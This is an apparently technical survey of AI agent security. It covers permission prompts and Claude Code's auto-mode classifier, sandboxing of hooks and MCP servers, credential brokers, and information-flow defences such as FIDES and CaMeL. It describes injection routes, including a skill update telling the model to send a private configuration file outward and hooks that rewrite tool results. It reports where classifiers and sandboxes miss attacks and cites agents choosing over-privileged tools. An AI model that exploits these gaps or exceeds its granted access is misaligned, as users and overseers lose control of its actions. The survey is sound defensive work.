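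Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same scenarios to test whether privilege labels change a model's choices. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10", but did not restrict which tools the model could use. On Qwen3.5-397B, the benchmark's measure of over-privileged selection fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Irrelevant labels of the same length, which gave response times, did not lower it by more than a fraction of a point on any model.

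Most of the improvement came from models delaying their use of high-privilege tools, not avoiding them. The labels led models to try all three low-privilege tools first, and the benchmark does not count high-privilege tools used after that. Every low-privilege tool would have worked on a second call. The table shows how often five of the eight models used a high-privilege tool at any point, and how often they finished without one. The instruction is to prefer minimum permissions and to retry at the same level first.

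| Model | Used a high-privilege tool: no labels → labels → labels and instruction | Finished without one: no labels → labels → labels and instruction |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 76.5% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 73.0% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 21.5% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 71.3% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 5.7% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 9.7% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 52.4% → 65.8% |
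| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 5.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 14.7% → 20.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a higher-privilege tool, but it also rarely finished the task. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once and then reported the failure to the user. This is safe, but it might frustrate users whose tools fail occasionally.

Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are easy to add to enforcement but can't replace it, which fits their data. They didn't test an enforced budget, so the main part of the elastic proposal remains untried. The labels would also have to come from someone other than the module's author, because the author could understate how much of the budget a powerful tool should use.

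### The 93% approval rate

Progent's expansions and the elastic proposal's exceptions both need an approver, who might approve almost any request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure is widely cited, but the source gives no sample size, time period or method for it.

A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 93% of the prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so most prompts were probably routine. The figure also excludes commands that users had already exempted from prompts.

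Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It gives a newer approval rate of 97% and describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people gradually stop reading.

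The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may well be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Still, 13.6% is very far from anything that deserves to be called review.

Users also switch the prompts off. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

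### Decisions made in advance

An administrator can take some decisions away from individual users. Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins, except for plugins that the administrator has forced on for everyone. With this setting on, the release-notes plugin's tidying hook runs only if the administrator has forced the plugin on. The exemption applies to the whole plugin, so it presumably also covers any hook that a later update adds.

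Other settings restrict HTTP hooks, which send each event to a web address. With `allowedHttpHookUrls`, Claude Code runs these hooks only if their addresses are on a list, and with `httpHookAllowedEnvVars`, it puts only listed environment variables into the request headers. Both lists apply even to the administrator's own hooks. But Claude Code merges the address list from all levels of settings, so a project's settings file may be able to add an address. The address list also doesn't cover command hooks, which can contact any host directly.

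Neither a user nor a project can switch off managed hooks with `disableAllHooks`, which protects a company's own guard hooks.

Project trust is a much broader decision. When someone opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, and in the version that Donenfeld and Vanunu described, one yes covered every hook in the project. The user answers before giving the agent any task, so the answer can't depend on what a task needs. Someone who opens a downloaded project just to ask what it does faces the same choice as someone who plans to work on it for a year.

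### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic reviewer. Anthropic introduced it in March and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

In auto mode, tools that can't change anything run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. The user's own rules still apply, except those broad enough to allow any code to run. A language-model classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

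The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they may contain injected text. The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags a call, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

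The classifier has to infer what the user authorised, much as Progent and SkillScope do. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked it. This was a real instance of the over-privileged choice that Yang and colleagues studied in simulation.

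In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

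Like the permission rules it supplements, the reviewer checks only tool calls, so it doesn't see what a hook's own process does.

### Fewer prompts or human approval

The experiment with paid testers is a good argument for fewer prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Automatic review seems better suited to the hundredth shell command of the day, when a developer may be tired and wants to finish a task.

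The case for human approval is that only users know what they meant, and the classifier's typical mistake is to misjudge this. Anthropic concedes that the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People also seem to pay more attention when a question is worth answering. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of these rejections will be about design rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans.

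This favours asking people for approval rarely and about something they can judge. The release-notes plugin can read the merged changes without a prompt, and a deny rule can block access to the password file. The plugin would ask for approval before posting, with a prompt that shows the finished text and its destination. Because there would be only one prompt per release, someone might read it.

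## Isolating a module's own code

Asking the user to approve a post only helps if the module posts through a tool call. Something outside the module has to check each file the module's own code opens and each connection it makes to keep that code within its scope.

### Code inside the harness's process

Claude Code mods, Pi extensions and Hermes hooks run in the harness's process and share its memory, so when one of them opens a file, the operating system attributes the access to the harness.

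A harness can offer a narrow programming interface to modules that run in its own process, but their code can usually bypass it, for example by calling the language's own file functions. A scope declared for such a module is therefore a promise by its author. Letta tells Letta Code users that "Mods are trusted code."

The same problem affects a harness's own checks. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over the input code could probably switch off the file checks.

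### A child process with fewer rights

A command hook or a local MCP server runs in its own process, which the operating system can start with fewer rights than the user has. macOS has the Seatbelt framework for this, and Linux users often use bubblewrap. The operating system then checks every file the process opens against a list of permitted paths, whatever language or library the module uses.

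Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a free tool still in beta, includes both methods. A user confines a program by putting the command `srt` in front of it. By default, the runtime blocks the network and allows writes only to a few folders of its own, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. If the user permits some hosts, connections go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested hostname against the user's list.

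Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the same package, and Anthropic notes that commands inside it can read almost the entire computer by default, including credential files. A user who wants to keep a module away from saved passwords should explicitly block read access to the files that store them.

Sandboxing probably adds little delay. Anthropic presents the runtime as a way to avoid the overhead of starting and managing a container, though it gives no measurements. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host. An MCP server that queries a database may therefore stop working.

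The release-notes plugin should not have this problem, since its hook can run without network or write access and its server needs access only to the issue tracker's address. But someone has to add `srt` to the plugin's configuration, and the next update may overwrite that change.

### What the built-in sandboxes cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which is off by default, covers the model's shell commands and the processes they start. Even when the sandbox is on, a plugin's command hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, according to Anthropic.

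A sandboxed command can't write to the files from which Claude Code loads settings, hooks and MCP servers, even if the user has allowed writes to the surrounding folder. Without that rule, the model could run a command that installs a hook, and the hook would then run outside the sandbox.

The built-in sandbox is the only kind of isolation that Claude Code can enforce across an organisation, but it is also the only kind that does not cover hooks. A company that wants every developer to use a container must enforce this with its own device-management tools.

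Codex is less clearly documented. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a boundary around the commands that Codex spawns, and its *Agent approvals & security* describes limits on "model-generated commands", but neither specifies whether hooks are inside the boundary. Vaughan (2026), in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*, writes that hooks run with the permissions of the Codex process, which would put them outside the boundary. Codex has also deliberately run trusted MCP tool calls outside the sandbox, because MCP servers often exist to reach external services.

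If that is right, the main protection against a Codex hook is the review before its first run. OpenAI's *Hooks* specifies that Codex records the user's trust against a hash, a short value calculated from the hook's definition, and skips the hook if the definition changes. Vaughan claims that changing the hook's script also triggers a new review, but Datadog Security Labs, which tested Codex with a malicious project, describes a review that covers the definition and not the files it refers to. If so, an attacker could replace the script without changing the approved definition. Codex required no separate review for the MCP server in the same project and started it before the first prompt, once the user had trusted the project.

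An agent harness can run hooks inside its sandbox, as GitHub's Copilot CLI does. GitHub specifies that when a user enables the session sandbox, command hooks from the repository, the user's settings and plugins run inside it under the same rules as the agent's shell commands. Each hook can also read the folder it came from, and a plugin's hook can write to its own data folder. A hook can't widen its access by choosing a different working directory or setting environment variables. It can deny a request to leave the sandbox but can't approve one.

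The sandbox breaks some hooks. Copilot can grant extra access for developer tools that it recognises in a hook's command, but it doesn't check the contents of scripts. A tool that works when the hook calls it directly may fail when a script calls it, because it can't reach its own cache or configuration. Copilot then shows a warning once per hook per session. Hooks that an administrator installs as company policy still run outside the sandbox, and GitHub advises against having them run scripts from the project.

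| Boundary | Plugin hooks | Local MCP servers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Outside | Outside |
| Claude Code run entirely within the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine | Inside | Inside |
| Codex's built-in sandbox | Outside, according to Vaughan | Outside for trusted servers, at least in earlier versions |
| Copilot CLI's session sandbox | Inside | Not part of the rules for hooks |

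### Containers and virtual machines

A container hides every host folder that isn't mounted in it and can have its own network rules. AgentBound runs each MCP server in a container.

The extra startup time hardly matters for a server, which can start once and keep running, but a hook may start afresh on every matching tool call. AgentBound's containers added 90 to 430 milliseconds at startup. At that rate, a hook that ran 200 times in a session would add 18 to 86 seconds. A long-running container could avoid most of this delay, but data from one call could remain there for the next.

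Containers share the host's kernel, so a module may escape through a flaw in it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers it the strongest separation. Docker Sandboxes, for example, gives an agent a small virtual machine with a synchronised copy of the project. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a secured runtime. Pirch and colleagues attribute the appeal of such wrappers to the difficulty of adding security to a finished agent.

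Most of these products put a single boundary around the whole agent. This protects the rest of the computer, but everything inside shares the same access. To run in the sandbox runtime, Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration and normally to the project folder, as well as a connection to Anthropic's servers. The tidying hook gets all of this access, though it needs none of it. OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs in a development container with its inner sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

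Write access to the configuration is especially risky because a module could add a hook that would run without a sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. The runtime automatically blocks writes to some of these files, and Anthropic tells users to deny writes to the others. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository downloaded later in the session.

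Agents hosted in the cloud get a fresh machine for each job. Copilot's cloud version runs hooks in a Linux sandbox that GitHub destroys when the job ends. By default, the sandbox's firewall allows only GitHub and Copilot addresses. Codex's cloud version first runs setup scripts, which can use the network and the user's secrets. It then removes the secrets and runs the agent offline unless the user enables internet access. A malicious hook that runs only in the agent phase therefore has access to little worth stealing and, by default, can't send it over the network. However, a malicious installation script could run during setup, when the secrets and the network are both available.

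### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many programming languages can compile to. A WebAssembly program runs inside a small runtime and can use only its own memory and the functions that the host passes to it. It can't open a file or a network connection unless the host provides a function for doing so. To let the program read one folder, the host gives it a handle to that folder, and the program can't refer to any other. The handle is similar to the unforgeable tokens that Hardy proposed for the compiler.

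WebAssembly can also confine a module that runs inside the harness's own process. The operating system can't distinguish the module from the harness, but the WebAssembly runtime checks what the module does. This protection depends on the runtime having no serious bugs and on which functions the host provides to the module. Providing a function that runs any shell command removes most of the protection.

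A WebAssembly program usually starts much faster than a container. Compatibility is worse, because the author has to compile the module to WebAssembly, and libraries that start other programs or rely on native code often won't work. Most existing hooks are short shell or Python scripts, which would need rewriting or an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

Microsoft released Wassette, a runtime of this kind for MCP tools, in August 2025. IronClaw also runs add-on tools in WebAssembly, but its file access control still had the weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents. Confining the add-ons therefore doesn't by itself protect the rest of the harness.

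### Separate environments for each app

IsolateGPT, a research prototype first described in 2024, separates apps more strictly than most current products do. It gives each third-party app its own environment, with its own language model and memory of past conversations. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request and chooses an app for it. Apps can't contact one another directly. If a travel app needs a date from a calendar app, it sends a structured request through the hub, which prompts the user for permission.

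Its designers measured a slowdown of under 30% for three-quarters of the queries they tested. Much of the overhead in a system like this is extra work for language models, which have to choose apps and pass messages between them, so it isn't comparable with the fraction of a second that a container takes to start.

Separate environments turned out not to be enough. ACE, published in 2025, demonstrated attacks on IsolateGPT in which a malicious app interfered with how the system planned or carried out a task. Its design therefore makes an abstract plan from trusted information before considering the installed apps, then matches apps to the steps. AgentBound isolates each server's code but leaves the shared model as it is, which takes fewer resources and works with existing agents.

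IsolateGPT's approach would be hard to apply to the release-notes plugin's hook. The hook is meant to change what the main model reads, so its output has to leave its environment.

### Running the module somewhere else

A remote MCP server has no access to the user's files or memory. It receives the arguments of each tool call and sends back a result. Each call requires a network round trip, and the operator can change the server's code without the user noticing.

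The customer's own network rules may not apply to every MCP server an agent uses. OpenAI's agents reach some MCP servers from the customer's environment and other, remote servers from OpenAI's own service. A firewall around the customer's environment can limit connections to the first group but not to the second, because those connections don't pass through it.

This arrangement suits the issue-tracker server, since the finished notes have to go to the tracker anyway. It doesn't suit the hook, because test logs can contain file paths, customer data and sometimes passwords.

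### Narrow tokens and MCP scopes

The issue tracker can also enforce its own limits. When the server posts a note, it includes an access token, a secret string that identifies the user and the operations the token allows. If the token allows only creating notes in one project, the tracker refuses a request to delete the project, regardless of where the request came from or how the module obtained the token.

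OpenAI gives a machine that runs an agent's tools a key that can only connect environments. The application that manages the agent holds a separate key with broader rights. A module that steals the machine's key therefore can't use it to open other sessions or read the customer's stored secrets.

MCP's optional rules for obtaining tokens apply to servers reached over the web and are based on OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons. Local servers usually take their credentials from environment variables, so they may receive whatever broad token the developer already has.

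Under the November 2025 version, a server can reject a call whose token has too little scope and name the scope it needs. The harness can then ask the user to approve that scope, so a connection can start with read access and add write access later. A token request must also name the server the token is for, and a server must reject tokens meant for another server. A server may not forward a token it receives to a different service. These rules address the confused deputy problem, because without them a malicious server could use a token meant for itself to act in the user's name elsewhere.

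The protocol doesn't define the scopes. One tracker may offer "create notes in this project", while another offers only "read" and "write", and "write" may include deletion. Harnesses also adopt new versions of the protocol at different speeds. Codex 0.147.0 supported the July 2026 version only for users who opted in, according to Crosley, who maintains a guide to Codex.

### Keeping secrets away from the module

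A module can use a token without holding it if a broker keeps the token and adds it to the module's outgoing requests. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside the sandbox.

Claude Code can do something similar on the user's machine. If the user marks a credential as masked, sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy substitutes the real value. If the command logs the credential or sends it to an unapproved host, it exposes only the placeholder.

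The proxy has to decrypt traffic to find the placeholder, which requires a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental. Some requests to Amazon's cloud services include a signature calculated from their contents. The proxy can re-sign most of these requests with the real key, but not streaming uploads. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files entirely, so tools that need them stop working.

The user should also specify which hosts may receive each credential. Otherwise, the proxy inserts the credential into requests to every host on the sandbox's list, including hosts that don't need it.

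Masking covers only commands inside Claude Code's built-in sandbox, so it doesn't help with hooks or local MCP servers. Claude Code's optional scrubbing of environment variables applies to both. That would be enough for the tidying hook, which needs no credentials, but the MCP server would lose its tracker token if it got the token from one of the removed variables.

A broker stops a module from stealing a secret but not from using it. A malicious tracker server behind a broker could still delete projects if the real token allowed that, so the token still needs narrow permissions.

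### What a permitted host can receive

The table shows how each layer would apply to the release-notes plugin, assuming that someone sets it up for each component separately.

| Layer | Tidying hook | Issue-tracker server |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Restricted process | No network or writes; credential files denied | Only the tracker's address; credential files denied |
| Container | Only the hook's own files visible; possible delay on every run | Only the server's own files visible; one delay at startup |
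| WebAssembly | Receives a log and returns text; needs rewriting | Receives a function for contacting the tracker; needs rewriting |
| Remote service | Operator receives every log | Operator receives only what the model sends |
| Narrow token | Needs none | Can create notes in one project |
| Secret broker | Needs none | Never sees the real token |

With these limits in place, the hook's code cannot send data out directly, and network rules of this kind interfered with some of HookPry's attacks. The server is harder to contain because it has to contact the tracker. Anthropic warns that any form of isolation that allows outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read. A permitted connection to the tracker uses the same hostname whether it carries release notes or a customer list.

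A firewall that filters by address gives less protection when it permits a large shared service. Copilot's cloud sandbox allows connections to GitHub and contains two GitHub tokens as environment variables, which a hook there can presumably read. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that permits GitHub's address also permits connections to an attacker's repository. A token limited to one repository would stop a module from using the developer's account to publish elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop a module that contains its own token, because the firewall checks the address and not the account.

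A proxy that decrypts traffic could check which account or project each request names. It could block an upload to a stranger's repository, but it would have more trouble detecting a secret hidden in an ordinary release note.

Limiting the module's access to sensitive data is more reliable. If the tracker server runs in its own container, it can't open the project's password file. The file's contents can reach the tracker only if the model reads them and copies them into a note.

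## When a module acts through the model

A module's instructions alone can get the model to do that copying. Suppose the release-notes skill's manifest lets it read the repository and write a draft but gives it no network access, while the user lets the model fetch web pages. An update adds a line to the skill's instructions telling the model to send the notes to an outside service for checking, along with a private configuration file for context. The skill can't contact the service itself, but if the model complies, the harness receives a web request from the model, whose own rules allow it.

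Even a perfect sandbox around the skill's scripts would make no difference, because none of them ran. SkillGuard would block the request only if nothing else in its session record allowed it. Hooks that return text and MCP servers that supply tool descriptions can also act through the model in this way. In Li and colleagues' HookPry experiments, hooks that only passed text to the model still succeeded on 56% of their targets. A setting that stops a plugin from changing the prompt prevents this, but skills need to add text to the prompt to work.

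### Influence carries authority

To close the gap, the system should let an action influenced by a module's text use only authority that the module also holds. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for organisations. In its example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Ben's text determines what the agent writes, so the agent may update the record only if both Ava and Ben have permission to do so.

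A module can take Ben's place. Let *I*(*a*) be the set of everyone and everything whose text influenced an action *a*, including the user, and let *E*ᵢ be the effective scope of each member *i*. The harness permits *a* only if

*a* ∈ ⋂ *E*ᵢ, taken over every *i* in *I*(*a*)

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes the confused deputy in similar terms: "The deputy possesses the authority; the execution does not." Hardy's compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the user's request did not carry that permission.

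Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why the model can't enforce this rule by itself. If it receives exactly the same text from an authorised colleague in one run and an attacker in another, a fixed check that uses only the text must give the same answer both times. It therefore either lets the attacker through or blocks the colleague. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of who wrote the text.

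One paper proves that its system never lets an action exceed the authority of anyone recorded as influencing it. The proof assumes that the system checks every action against current permissions and that its record of influences is complete. A complete record is difficult to keep. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma Security's finding that defenders can see when a skill loads but can only guess which later actions it caused. To be safe, a harness therefore has to treat everything in the message list as having influenced the next tool call.

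Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that an agent under this rule can still finish its work. Their AgentDojo runs involve only reading data, so they don't test the rule on actions that change anything.

### Two modules with nothing in common

Suppose the user asks the agent to draft and post the release notes. The model's input contains the skill's instructions and the tracker server's tool descriptions. The table applies the rule to four operations.

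| Operation | User | Release-notes skill | Tracker server | With both modules in the input |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the merged changes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Write the draft | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Create a note in the tracker | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Send data to another website | Yes | No | No | Blocked |

The rule stops the skill from leaking the configuration file, but it also blocks the job the team installed the plugin to do, because each module has exactly the permissions it needs and the modules have none in common. The tidying hook needs no access to files or hosts, so once its summary is in the message list, the intersection is empty regardless of what the other modules are permitted to do. This gives module authors another reason to request more permissions than their modules need.

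Even unused skills can count as influencing an action, because their names and descriptions are already in the system prompt, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes. Under a strict reading of the rule, every skill influences every action. If five skills each allowed a random half of the possible operations, only about 3% would be allowed by all five.

*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) uses the same intersection for events with several causes. In the paper, an empty result means that the inputs together give no authority, although each may be valid separately. If a system needs the combination, someone has to authorise it explicitly. For the release-notes plugin, the user could approve a single combined operation, in which the agent posts notes drafted with this skill to this project. The approval would need to exclude the configuration file, or the skill could still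 have the model copy it into the notes.

### FIDES and labels that follow data

Another way to keep the intersection from emptying is to let the agent use a piece of text without letting the planning model read it. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, does this with labels:

1. The harness gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a list of people who may read it. The user's request is trusted.
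2. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable.
4. The planning model can also open a variable. Its contents then enter the conversation, which takes on their label.
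5. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels. It may require that the agent chose the call in a trusted conversation, that every recipient may read the data, or both.

When FIDES combines data, it marks the result untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part can read the result. Costa and colleagues also describe a version whose integrity label lists everyone who might have written the data. This list would supply most of *I*(*a*), but they tested only the trusted/untrusted version.

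For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The quarantined model writes the summary into a variable, and the planning model sends it without reading it. An instruction in one email can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient. If the planning model needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the system can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. That answer has little room for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it.

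Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover four simulated settings. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policy checks, none did. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
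| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Hiding data saved some of the tasks that labels alone would have lost, but the total loss was still about 34 percentage points. Costa and colleagues call this loss "modest", which seems to understate it. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better, and FIDES with o1 came within 6.3% of the undefended agent when the policy checks were switched off. Some of the loss is deliberate, since several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

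*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with another tracker, NeuroTaint. FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted data had no effect on the action, and it missed 23 of 40 cases where the data influenced the agent's choice of steps. NeuroTaint raised 1 false alarm and missed 3 cases, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in a control group with several sources on overlapping topics. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES's guarantee covers direct data flows but not information leaked through the order of tool calls.

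In the published FIDES algorithm, the policy check runs outside the language model. This doesn't match the stronger criticism in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the model. The model does decide when to open a variable, and a bad decision can keep the agent from finishing its task.

### CaMeL and a plan made in advance

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted data away from the planning model altogether. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

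1. A privileged model receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model without tools to extract it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

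Suppose the plan looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but might get the quarantined model to extract the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source blocks the message, but it also blocks messages to Bob's real address, because that address came from the same untrusted channel.

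Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49. Another 22 failed with both CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Both systems blocked a further 17. The run didn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many more tasks would have been completed without CaMeL's protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% on AgentDojo, which is less than the GPT-4o results imply for FIDES.

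CaMeL's fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are clear from the user's request. It works less well for debugging, where each test result may change what the agent should do next. FIDES can open a variable and continue with fewer permissions, while CaMeL's planner has to include the possible branches in advance.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, whose dynamic features make a plan hard to verify before it runs. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. It can express 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every incident ticket the agent opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker gives the privileged model an example of the failure so that the model can repair the plan.

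### Keeping the original tool result

All these systems depend on accurate records of where text came from. If the tidying hook shortens a test log and the harness labels the summary as the test command's output, the record omits the hook, and the hook's text gets the test tool's authority.

Li and colleagues didn't build the record of changes that they suggest, but a harness could combine it with labels as follows:

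1. Save the tool's result before any hook receives it.
2. Give the hook a copy, and store its answer with the hook's name and version and a hash of the original.
3. Label the changed text with both the tool and the hook as sources.
4. Keep the original available to the user and to later checks.

Researchers have built parts of this. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a tool layer for agents that design genetic material, freezes each tool result and its record of origin so later steps can't alter either by ordinary assignment. *Janus* (2026) keeps a durable log in which an agent step can include hashes of the model's input and output. Its proxy for MCP servers also delays calls with outside effects until it has committed the record.

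A record of origin can't establish that a result is true, as *PEN-STACK* acknowledges. It also blocks nothing by itself, so AgentDojo's counts of stopped attacks and completed tasks are a poor measure of it. The harness could make a false summary easier to spot by passing the test command's exit code to the model unchanged. If a hook turned three failures into "all tests passed", the model would then have evidence that the summary was false.

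### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to tracking influence is that labels accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep. Each time an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest label, and nothing in the basic scheme relaxes it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an end point where every piece of data is labelled "everything", which makes the labels useless. The problem predates language models. Biba's low-water-mark rule lowers a program's trust level when it reads less trusted data, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that LOMAC, which brought the rule to ordinary computers, exposed the same conflict between security and usefulness.

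*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured label creep in simulated networks of agents, without running a language model. Once an agent handled sensitive data, it kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The measure was the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because the data passed through fewer intermediaries. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. So did splitting the work among more agents, but in densely connected networks the number of channels to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Labels kept spreading even with an ideal network for each task, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels. Their measure probably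 overstates the damage, since a policy may still allow a call made under a sensitive label.

One reply is to identify the messages that influenced an answer, then generate the answer again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues describe this method, which comes from Siddiqui and others. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. This is safer than asking a model to declare that a message had no influence, because the second run leaves that message out.

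Labels can also apply to individual arguments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) records the source of every argument in a tool call and requires separate authority for the choice of tool, the target and the effect. A skill could then supply the text of a release note without gaining authority over which project receives it. This suits the plugin well because the harness can set the project in advance.

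Kolluri and colleagues rely more on the user. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but lets the planning model see the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% without approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this agent is the fair baseline, because earlier studies compared restricted agents with undefended ones that could act freely. That baseline is reasonable for users who keep permission prompts on, but many switch them off.

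Endorsement also depends on the user reading the text. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a clearly dangerous command, and a malicious sentence in a long email is harder to notice. Hiding data and labelling individual arguments seem better first choices, because they limit what the text can influence without anyone having to vouch for it.

### Whether a skill can be untrusted data

FIDES and CaMeL are designed for attackers who control outside data, such as emails and web pages, and they treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trustworthy. Costa and colleagues explicitly trust system messages and tool descriptions, and Kolluri and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions from scope for all three systems. A skill's description is part of the system prompt, so a hostile skill is trusted from the start. The AgentDojo results therefore provide little evidence about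 malicious skills.

Putting the skill on the untrusted side creates a different problem, because the planning model can't follow instructions that the harness hides in a variable. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt* (2025) points out that defences that look for instructions in data can't work on skills, which consist of instructions. The wording often doesn't reveal which instructions are malicious, either. In *Skill-Inject* (2026), the benchmark used in SkillGuard's tests, 41 of the 71 injected instructions could be legitimate or harmful depending on the situation.

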